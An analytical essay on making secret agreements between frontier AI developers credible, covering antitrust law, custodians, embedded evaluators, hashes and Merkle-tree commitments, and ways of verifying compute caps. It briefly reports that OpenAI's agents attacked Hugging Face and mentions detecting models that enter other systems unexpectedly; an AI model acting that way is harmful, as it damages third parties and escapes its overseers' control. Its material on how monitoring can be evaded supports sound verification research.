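Custody between rival developers poses a legal problem that the IAEA never faced, because two competitors who agree to build less may be breaking the law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow, or "pace", the development of their most capable models. He proposed, among other things, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety checkpoints and perhaps on limits to training compute. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that a court could see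 such an agreement as a restriction on output, which American antitrust law treats as one of the most serious offences between competitors.

The agreement's legality depends largely on how a court classifies it. If its only purpose is to restrict production, it is illegal "per se", meaning the court will not consider its benefits, and safety would almost certainly be no defence. If the restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs benefits against harms. Holland & Knight distinguish a joint promise to slow capability development from a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The sealed compute cap looks much more like the joint promise to slow development.

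Specialists disagree about how great the danger is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an American consumer group, who thought the companies had limited their own options by talking about slowing down instead of common safety protocols. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and are lawful. A European case suggests that agreements on technical limits are particularly risky. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

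*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes an unenthusiastic response from officials. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning protecting established firms from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Antitrust Division, thought existing law already left room for cooperation on safety, and said that any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting".

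The government now gives companies less guidance on how far they can legally cooperate with competitors. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticises the Biden administration for withdrawing the official guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. A 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases.

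Giving notice of a joint research venture would help only a little, because the statute offers "only partial protection" for pacing agreements, according to Holland & Knight. It excludes most agreements that restrict what members may research outside the venture, and a cap on each company's own training would be such a restriction.

Four subscribers to AI services have already filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They allege that the coordination began in July 2026 and reduced the value of their subscriptions. The article does not mention a sealed text.

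A custodian could make matters worse for the companies and for itself. In 2003 the European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Zurich consultancy, a symbolic €1,000 for its part in a cartel among chemical manufacturers. The firm had organised meetings and kept the cartel's agreements in its safe. In a later case the Commission fined the same firm €348,000. Developers who want a custodian for a compute cap therefore have good reason to approach the authorities first. The Justice Department will review a proposed collaboration and say whether it intends to mount a challenge. It normally publishes the request and its answer, so the existence of the cap would probably become public, though the companies might persuade the department to withhold the number.

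### Embedded evaluators and the Accord's auditors

The nearest equivalents in AI are the outside evaluators whom developers have begun to admit to their offices. Amodei promised in September 2026 that these evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise within days. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One source described proposals to have employees watch the evaluators at work and to stop anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

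Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval rights over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Sources said that both companies were seeking strict control on 5 October, but that Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October. Reuters saw a contract of a kind already in use that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

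A week later Anthropic announced terms with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

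OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so.

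Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could choose which staff Apollo spoke to. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that there were no standards for such work yet, and that it expected the relationships to deepen.

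The White House Accord on Super Intelligence adds external auditors, which its six signatories are to hire by 31 December. CNA reported that at the 3 December meeting that set this date, the companies also agreed to form internal teams to monitor model safety, to announce by 31 December a process for detecting models that enter other systems unexpectedly, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The Accord does not specify how outside reviews should work.

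Neither arrangement gives an outsider custody of agreement terms. The evaluators get access to models at different stages of training, source code, training data, monitoring records and some of the people who work with them. None of the published descriptions gives them the right to see a company's agreements with other developers or with governments. METR might come across a sealed annex in Anthropic's files, but it could not insist on seeing one, and Anthropic might redact any mention of it. The Accord's auditors are to monitor model safety, and they start from a public text.

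The evaluators could still supply information that a custodian lacks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information that the company considers too sensitive to publish, and offers evaluators deep access instead. An evaluator who knew how much compute a training run had used could report the figure to a custodian who knew the cap. Together they could establish a breach without either learning everything. Some of the evaluators' terms would also suit a custodian. If B blocked a release, C could say so publicly, just as METR can question a redaction and Apollo can report a refused attestation.

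### Objections and replies

A custodian may hesitate to embarrass the companies that pay it. AI evaluation already has this problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate it, and admits that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years, so Accenture is Anthropic's business partner as well as its evaluator. The pressure need not be financial. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated and published a report. They stood by their findings, but told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in again had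 influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

Custody is easier to protect from this pressure than evaluation, because it costs little and requires few decisions. A and B can pay C the whole fee at the start for a fixed term, give up any right to dismiss it, and write a release condition that leaves it no discretion. If one party breaches the agreement, a custodian that pleased the offender would anger the victim, though this safeguard disappears if both have cheated. C may also worry about future clients, but that could work either way, since clients have little reason to hire a custodian that never releases anything.

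A secret is more likely to leak when more people know it. In the earlier example, two parties had about a 90% chance of keeping a secret for a year, and adding an equally discreet custodian lowers this to about 86%. Supporters can reply that C need not open the envelope, or that A and B can split the text among several custodians. If C has to read it, C can limit access to a small team. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR does something like this at Anthropic, where even METR researchers who work with the company on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. The parties' own copies may be the greater risk. The Associated Press never revealed who had shown it the Parchin draft, and the source need not have worked for the IAEA.

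Court orders are harder to resist. Boston College promised former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland that it would keep their recorded interviews private until they died. In 2011 the US government, acting for the British police, subpoenaed some of the recordings, and American courts made the college surrender part of the collection. Plaintiffs who sue AI companies could try to subpoena a sealed annex. A private custodian would have to obey a court order, though it can promise to notify A and B and to ask the judge to keep the text confidential. An international organisation is safer because its archives usually have legal immunity. Many people would object to that immunity if the companies had used a compute cap to hide a cartel. The best reply may be that custody is suitable only for agreements that the parties could defend in court.

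A government can also pressure a custodian without a public trial. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used secret subpoenas to obtain records from SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks and kept a copy of its data in the United States. SWIFT later arranged for messages sent within Europe to be stored there, but in 2010 the European Union agreed to let the United States request some of them. Storing documents outside a government's territory therefore gives only partial protection. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, a custodian in either country would be useless to the other. A third country might be acceptable to both if it depended heavily on neither, but few countries with the necessary expertise meet that condition.

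Finally, a custodian could choose what to release, or when. It might publish B's breach but leave out the exception that excused it, or wait until the week of B's stock-market listing. A and B can prevent much of this by agreeing at the start what C will publish and when, and by allowing each party to attach a reply. If C had to publish everything at once, an arbitrator might avoid finding a minor breach because doing so would expose any real secrets in the annex. The parties could instead have C publish the finding first, then the clause that B broke, and the whole annex only if B repeats the breach or refuses to put it right.

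## The case for cryptographic commitments

Developers A and B can stop a custodian from altering their annex unnoticed by publishing a short value that only the exact text will reproduce. Arms-control researchers have proposed such commitments for nuclear declarations, and computer scientists for secret court orders. Nobody has reported an AI agreement that uses one, so the case for them rests on mathematics and these proposals.

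### How a hash fixes a hidden text

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA3-256, a widely used standard, produces a hash of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a cap from 2 × 10^27 operations to 3 × 10^27 gives a completely different one. A and B publish the hash when they sign the annex. If A reveals the annex years later, anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published value.

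A rival must not be able to recover the text from the hash, and a dishonest party must not be able to prepare two annexes with the same hash and later reveal whichever one suits it. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten write that a brute-force attack on an n-bit hash takes about 2^n attempts to recover a text and about 2^(n/2) to find two texts with the same hash. For a 256-bit hash, even the easier attack needs about 3 × 10^38 attempts, which would take a machine making a trillion attempts a second about ten billion billion years.

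These figures hold only if an attacker has no good guesses about the text. Suppose a rival knows the annex's wording, because A and B adapted a standard form, and thinks the cap is one of 1,000 plausible numbers. The rival can use a laptop to write out all 1,000 versions, hash each one and find the match in under a second.

A and B can prevent this by adding a salt, a long random number, to the annex before hashing it. With a 256-bit salt, the rival would have to guess the cap and the salt together, which is infeasible. A and B must keep the salt as carefully as the text, because the annex alone cannot reproduce the published hash.

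### Who agreed, and when

A hash does not show who agreed to the text, so B could claim that A invented the annex and published its hash without B's involvement. Digital signatures let A rebut this claim. Each company signs with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If both companies sign the hash, each can later prove that the other's key was used to sign the same text. The signature does not prove that the person who used the key had authority to do so, or that the key had not been stolen.

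A time-stamp proves that the hash existed by a certain date. The companies could get one by printing the hash in a newspaper or sending it to a time-stamping service. Time-stamping would expose the backdated amendment described earlier, because its hash would have no time-stamp from the date on the amendment.

A and B can prove that a text is recent by including a random number that an outside body has just published, which they could not have known earlier. A time-stamp alone cannot prove this, since they may have written the text years before. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that a party sign a new commitment at regular intervals, with each signature covering a hash of the previous signed commitment. Nobody could then remove or replace one year's terms without breaking the chain of hashes.

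With a signed and salted hash, A can prove that the annex exists and what it says without help from a custodian or anyone else. In the earlier illustrative figures, this gives A a 0.64 chance of proving a breach to outsiders, the same as if the limit had been published. But A can also reveal the annex even if B has kept its word. For that reason, Robert Kennedy would probably have refused to sign even a hash of Khrushchev's letter.

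### An escrow for North Korea's nuclear sites

The most detailed plan for using hashes in an international agreement concerns North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of the country's nuclear and missile sites early in any disarmament process. North Korea had reason to fear that the declaration would become a target list if the talks collapsed. In 2019 Philippe and colleagues proposed that North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the start and reveal it one site at a time. Their plan builds on *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which suggested a similar commitment for stocks of warheads.

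The plan lays a grid over a rectangle that covers North Korea, six degrees of latitude by seven of longitude. With points spaced one minute (a sixtieth of a degree) apart, the grid has 6 × 7 × 60² = 151,200 points. Each coordinate fits in nine bits, so 18 bits can identify any point.

These strings serve as directions through a Merkle tree. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to a grid point and stores a commitment either to information about a site there or to the absence of one. The next level up holds a hash of each pair of leaves, and each higher level hashes pairs from the level below until one hash remains, called the root. North Korea would publish only the root. To open one point, it would reveal the information there and the 18 neighbouring hashes along the path to the root. The hashes take up only 576 bytes.

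The information about each site also comes in layers. The outer message for a storage site contains a random number from North Korea, another from the inspectors to show that the commitment is recent, and basic facts such as the site's type and location. It also contains the hash of an inner message, which lists the site's warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could therefore show that a site was on its list and wait months to reveal what was there.

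After North Korea opened each entry, inspectors would visit the site and check that it matched. If the United States suspected a site that North Korea had not yet revealed, it could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that location. If the entry listed a site, both sides could plan a later inspection. If the entry was empty, a special inspection would have to check that nothing prohibited was happening there. A false declaration would therefore be risky from the first day, although cryptography alone could not show that it was false.

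The plan can address completeness because a map has a limited number of points, and North Korea must commit to an answer for every one. Nobody can list every promise that two developers might make. A and B could commit to answers on a fixed list of topics, such as whether any customer is exempt from the cap. A false "no" would then be a provable lie if a side letter later surfaced, but inspectors could not find the letter by checking a location on a map.

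### Opening one clause of an annex

The same structure works on a much smaller scale for an annex with eight clauses. A and B hash each clause with its salt, then hash the results in pairs to get four values, then two, then a single root, which they publish. To open clause 3, A reveals the clause's text and salt and three other hashes: the hash of clause 4, the hash that covers clauses 1 and 2, and the hash that covers clauses 5 to 8. A reader hashes clause 3 with its salt, combines the result with the other three hashes in order, and checks that the final value equals the published root.

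Each clause needs its own salt. Opening clause 3 reveals the hash of clause 4. If clause 4 specifies only whether the cap counts fine-tuning and has no salt of its own, a reader could find the answer by hashing both possible versions and comparing the results.

Selective opening can also mislead. Clause 3 might set a cap of 2 × 10^27 operations while clause 7 exempts every model built for a government customer. If A opened only clause 3, the proof would be valid, but anyone checking it could wrongly conclude that the cap applied to every model. The parties could reduce this risk by agreeing to put every exception in the clause it changes, or by always opening a contents page that lists the connections between clauses.

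It also matters who chooses which clause to open. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence if inspectors could pick sites at random, although North Korea might prefer to start with sites that were already known. The same problem arises when a state makes a promise without a treaty partner to choose what is checked. *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig's 2025 report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), proposes "demonstrative verification". A state could announce a limit on its deployed intercontinental missiles and make a cryptographically protected declaration about its silos. Random numbers from a public source would help select the silos to check, and satellite images would provide independent evidence that they were empty.

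A and B could borrow the random selection and use a public random number to choose one clause to open each year. A single embarrassing clause among the eight would have a one-in-eight chance of being opened in the first year and, without repeats, a three-in-eight chance within three years. The rest of the method suits hidden terms less well, because Patton and Podvig require the state to set out its obligation clearly.

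### Splitting the text among several custodians

If A and B want to prevent either company from opening the annex alone, they still need custodians. They could encrypt the text and divide the key among five custodians, so that any three can recover it but two cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979 that relies on school algebra.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The companies choose a random quadratic curve whose value at x = 0 is 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + x². Five custodians each receive one point on the curve. The values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three custodians can work out the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two points are not enough, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through them. Real systems use much larger numbers and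 arithmetic that wraps around, so that two points give no information about the key.

The number of shares needed to recover the key determines how the system fails. Suppose each custodian has a 10% chance of leaking its share and a 20% chance of being unavailable when needed, independently of the others.

| Shares needed, out of five | Chance that enough shares leak | Chance that too few are available |
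|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |

Requiring three shares reduces both risks compared with a single custodian, who would have a 10% chance of leaking the key and a 20% chance of being unavailable. Requiring more shares would make a leak less likely but make it more likely that nobody could open the text after a breach.

Correlated failures remove much of this benefit. If there is also a 4% chance that a single event, such as a flaw in software that every custodian uses, exposes all the shares, the risk of a leak rises from 0.9% to about 4.8%. If the custodians always fail together, five are no better than one. Custodians in different countries, with different suppliers and funding, therefore give more protection than a larger number of similar ones.

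Sharing the key does not stop A from revealing its own copy of the annex and proving that it is genuine. To prevent such proof, A and B could give the custodians shares of the salt, with neither company keeping a copy. A would then know the terms but could not match them to the published hash until three custodians cooperated, and the custodians would never hold the text. But a trusted device, or a joint calculation by the two companies, would have to create the salt and compute the hash without revealing the salt to either company.

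### Treaties that enforce themselves

Even with the key divided, someone has to decide whether B has broken the agreement. Some scholars hope to avoid this by writing the agreement as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain (a public record of transactions maintained by a network of computers). The program would hold money from both sides and pay the victim automatically after a breach.

*Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) tests this idea on a non-aggression pact between two countries. If one accuses the other of attacking, the program cannot determine who is right, because it can use only information already on the blockchain. Someone both countries trust has to supply the answer, so enforcement is not automatic.

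Advocates have suggested two substitutes for this arbitrator. One is a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an attack has taken place. An ordinary market still needs a trusted person to settle the contracts, and if the market price settled them instead, traders could manipulate it. The other is a set of internet-connected sensors, but a faulty sensor could trigger a payment by accident, and whoever ran the sensors would become the trusted third party.

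Both countries would also have to deposit money in advance, because the program cannot seize funds it does not hold. Lehmann notes that states have put large sums into ordinary escrow. Iran deposited about $3.95 billion, in 2024 prices, under the Algiers Accords of 1981, and Libya deposited about $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003. A smart treaty would need a similar sum in cryptocurrency, which might lose its value before the treaty expired. The arrangement's security would also depend on private keys. If the arbitrator lost its key, nobody could report a breach, and anyone who stole the key could send the money to either side.

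The main drawback of a smart treaty for undisclosed terms is that anyone can read it. A and B could avoid this by putting only a hash of the annex on the blockchain and letting an arbitrator who had read the text decide when to release the money. But this is an ordinary custody arrangement with a cash deposit. The deposit could still strengthen it, since B would lose money after a breach whether or not outsiders cared about its reputation. Outsiders would also see the payment and learn that the arbitrator had ruled against B, but not which term B had broken.

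### Lessons from secret court orders

American courts often seal the orders that require technology companies to hand over customers' data. Outsiders may not know how many orders exist or whether officials obey them, which is much the same problem that a secret annex poses. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* (2017), Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park proposed that agencies post commitments to their secret records on a public ledger, together with proofs that the records follow the rules. The ledger would prevent backdating, and the proofs would work even if the rules were also secret, because the agencies would commit to those as well.

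In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (2018), Jonathan Frankle, Park, Goldwasser and two colleagues designed a fuller system for the federal courts and built a prototype. A judge would post a commitment to each sealed order, and the public could notice if a court failed to unseal it on time. The courts could also jointly calculate statistics, such as how many orders they had issued, without revealing the details of any case.

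Part of this would be easy to apply to AI policy. If the White House had published a salted hash of its framework for reviewing frontier models when it finished the text, anyone could later check whether a released version was the original. The hash would have revealed none of the text and made it much harder to rewrite it secretly.

The courts have an advantage that two private developers lack, because officials would have a strong reason to record every order if companies refused to obey any that was missing from the ledger. A and B could try to copy this by agreeing that a term has no force unless its hash is in the published chain, but, like an entire-agreement clause, this wouldn't stop them from honoring a side letter they both wanted.

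### What a hash cannot prove

A commitment proves only that a text has not changed. Until A opens the text, readers can't tell from the hash whether the annex is serious or a blank page. Once A opens it, they know what the companies signed, but not whether the companies meant it or whether any statement of fact in it was true. If B had falsely stated in the annex that it had trained no model above the cap, the hash would still match.

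The companies might also have signed another annex. They could use commitments to deceive people by preparing five annexes with different caps, time-stamping all five and later opening the one that fitted their conduct. A single numbered chain in an agreed public place would make this harder, since outsiders could ask about the four unopened hashes, but it would not reveal a chain kept somewhere else.

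Publishing a hash of the annex does not force the companies to reveal its text. If both have exceeded the cap, neither has much reason to reveal it, and each can claim to have lost the salt. Outsiders can draw conclusions from a refusal only if the companies had publicly promised to reveal the annex on a certain date or after a certain event.

A time-lock puzzle removes the need for cooperation by encrypting the text so that recovering it takes years of computing, but it is hard to set for a particular date. In 1999 the cryptographer Ronald Rivest published a puzzle he expected to take 35 years. The programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

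### Commitments that must last for decades

In late 2026, people had new reason to ask how long cryptography would last. On 2 December, three American agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use" (Hindustan Times' *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*). The agencies did not think the advances posed "an immediate and widespread threat", and the White House repeated this assessment the next day (CNA). One of the three, the National Security Agency, sounded more worried in a separate release, calling the discoveries and advances in quantum computing a "significant threat" (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*).

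The best-documented discovery concerns lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the main American standards for resisting quantum computers. ML-KEM is used to exchange encryption keys, and ML-DSA to produce digital signatures. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers that it said its unreleased Claude models had helped produce. One described a quantum attack on some of the problems that both standards use. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the attack would need a machine with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which would take more atoms to build than the observable universe contains. According to The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026), Anthropic nevertheless said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in the kind of lattice that the standards use.

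None of this breaks a salted hash, because hash functions such as SHA3-256 do not use lattices. Cryptographers have long expected quantum computers to weaken hash functions much less than they weaken most current signatures. The best-known quantum search method would cut the work of recovering a text from a 256-bit hash to about 2^128 steps, which is still far beyond what is feasible.

Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, expects AI to have little success against established hash functions, because their designers deliberately remove the mathematical structure that an attacker could exploit and experts have already spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses. This is one cryptographer's forecast, made four months before the December statements. He excludes hash functions with a simpler algebraic structure, such as Poseidon, which some zero-knowledge proof systems use.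 Claude had already improved some methods of analysing Poseidon, according to bin.ua's *Anthropic використала Claude для виявлення раніше невідомих криптографічних атак*. A developer that wanted its commitment to last for decades would do better with an ordinary hash function.

Even ordinary hash functions can become insecure over time. SHA-1 became an American standard in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. A 30-year agreement could outlast the security of its hash function. The damage to old commitments would be limited, because B would need to find a new text that matched a hash it had already published, which is much harder than preparing two matching texts in advance.

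A can also renew its evidence before the old function fails. It hashes the annex, the salt and the old commitment with a newer function, and has the result time-stamped. If someone breaks the old function ten years later, A can still show that it held this text when forging a match was infeasible. It does not need B's help to do this. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several hash functions from the start, so that the commitment holds as long as one of them does.

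Signatures are a greater worry because most current ones rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. In December, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using either method was affected. He said he had been briefed on something but could not give all the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether his advice reflects a new attack or general caution.

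Newer signature schemes are not necessarily safer. In July, Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had taken 60 hours to improve the strongest known attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and that the new attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Aumasson estimated the loss for one version at 20 bits or more out of 128, and judged the attack practical only against a toy version of the scheme.

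If someone learned to forge B's signature in 2040, B could claim that its signature on the annex was forged. A time-stamp from 2026 would rebut this by showing that the signature existed before anyone could have forged it. The companies could also use an existing American standard for signatures that rely only on hash functions. NPR reported that an independent group of cryptographers that reviewed Anthropic's papers recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and building systems that can replace any of them quickly.

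Secrecy is harder to renew than proof, because a rival that copies the encrypted annex today can keep the copy until it finds a way to read it, and changing the encryption later will not affect that copy. The National Security Agency says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Dividing a key by Shamir's method is safe against any amount of computing power as long as fewer shares leak than are needed to rebuild the key. But if the companies send the shares over the internet, a rival could record the messages and decrypt them later. The companies can avoid this risk by delivering the shares by hand.

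Finally, the companies may not hear about a new attack in time to respond. Cloudflare expects progress on quantum computers to become less public, and a government or AI developer that found a serious weakness might keep it secret for a while. A and B should therefore renew their hashes and signatures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, instead of waiting until the old ones are publicly broken.

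## Whether breach of a hidden rule can be detected

A published hash lets developer A prove what the sealed annex says, but not what developer B has done. Finding a breach requires comparing facts about B's conduct with the rule. Anyone with enough access can gather the facts, but only someone who knows the rule can make the comparison.

Most research on verifying AI agreements is about gathering facts. Much of it applies to hidden terms too, because a chip draws the same power whether or not the limit on its use is public.

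### What a monitor can measure

AI chips are the easiest thing to check because they are physical objects. MIRI, a research institute that argues for an international agreement to limit AI, says in its *Summary* that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a count that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million.

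Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their figure rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data centre above that size and missed four smaller ones. A site with 100 chips would fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a state hid it.

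Once a monitor knows where a data centre is, it can meter the electricity. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested how much this would reveal about Nvidia's A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy needed for one operation varies with the work and with settings that the operator controls. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. When the monitor could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the share that could stay hidden fell to about 6% in the most favourable case.

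Measuring training compute therefore requires records as well as meters. Baker and colleagues describe one approach in which the operator declares the code, data and results of each job, and the monitor re-runs randomly chosen parts on computers it trusts. Devices on the network cables can also log the traffic between chips, so that the monitor can check whether it fits the declared job. For some sites, Scher and Thiergart favour the simpler control of slowing the connections between groups of chips. The groups could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently share a large training run.

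A monitor can also test what a finished model can do. This suits a rule that limits capabilities, as long as the developer hands over the same model it uses. But MIRI warned in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A surprisingly good score might prompt an investigation into how the developer achieved it, but would not prove that the developer had broken a compute limit.

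Baker and colleagues sort the main methods for detecting violations into six layers: security features built into chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle catch a violation without the others. The three that depend on people could start with little preparation, but the three technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers solve many problems.

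Much work remains, for example on the security built into chips. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies made by Intel and its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Estimates of how long this work will take vary widely. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computation, but could after five years of serious effort. Experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted about verification hardware gave answers ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Research published in 2026 has clarified some of the problems, but consists largely of designs and small experiments.

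### Which hidden terms these methods suit

These methods work best for a compute limit because it is a quantity. A secret ban on a research method is much harder to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

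A developer would still need many more chips to learn whether a banned method worked at full scale. An inspector could then check the code of every large training run for the method. An automated reviewer could do the same and report only what it found, which would protect the developer's other secrets. In either case, the reviewer has to know which method the parties banned.

When a partner has secretly promised to share research results, the recipient can see whether anything has arrived, but not whether the partner has held something back. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to share knowledge of AI risks as verifiable today, with political limitations. Experiment records and the staff who ran the experiments would be far more useful than a power meter for checking whether such a hidden promise had been kept.

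| Method | Compute limit | Ban on a research method | Promise to share results | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting sites and counting chips | Shows the most that known chips could do | Little use | Little use | Usable now |
| Metering power | Gives a rough upper bound | Little use | Little use | Sensors and analysis need work |
| Re-running declared jobs and tapping networks | Good for known sites | Good for large runs if the reviewer knows the ban | Can show that a shared result is genuine | Needs development |
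| Secure chips | Could count operations directly | Could support some claims about work not done | Could show which run produced a result | Probably years away |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Good if staff know the size of a run | Often the best chance | Often the best chance | Usable now |

### When the parties watch each other

A and B both know the cap, so each only needs to find out what the other has done. States can use satellites, intercepted messages and informants without the other side's consent. Companies cannot lawfully do much of this, but they can write audit rights into their contract.

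A party that knows the rule knows where to look for a breach. If an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its advertised maximum, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would take about 16 years to reach the sealed cap of 2 × 10^27 operations. A site with 100,000 would take about 19 months. A can therefore look mainly for a few very large sites, unless B could combine many small ones.

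Supporters of private credibility can fairly reply that this is all the detection an agreement needs, since hiding the cap from the public doesn't make it harder for the partner to detect a breach. In the earlier illustrative figures, a party whose partner could prove nothing to outsiders still complied if the partner had more than an 83% chance of detecting a breach. If A has three independent ways of watching B, each with a 50% chance of success, it will detect a breach 87.5% of the time. With only two, it will do so 75% of the time, which is not enough.

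The three methods may not be independent, however. If B moves the work to an undeclared site and uses a small, carefully vetted team, it evades the meters, the inspectors and most potential whistleblowers at once. A may also discover the breach too late to prevent it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that learning of a prohibited run after the developer has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". A can still retaliate, but B already has the model.

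Evidence from spying is also hard to use in public because it could expose the source. Monitoring by a partner therefore protects that partner reasonably well, but it does little to protect the public when both parties would prefer to ignore their agreement.

### When a monitor knows the rule

The parties can give the annex to a monitor that also has access to their data centres. Like a custodian that judges compliance, this monitor can decide for itself whether a party has committed a breach.

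The monitor does not have to check everything. Suppose B declares 150 computing jobs in a year and falsifies the records of five. The monitor picks 30 records at random and checks them thoroughly, leaving 120 unchecked. The chance that all five false records are among those 120 is:

120/150 × 119/149 × 118/148 × 117/147 × 116/146 ≈ 0.32

The monitor therefore has about a 68% chance of finding at least one. Checking 60 records would raise this to about 93%.

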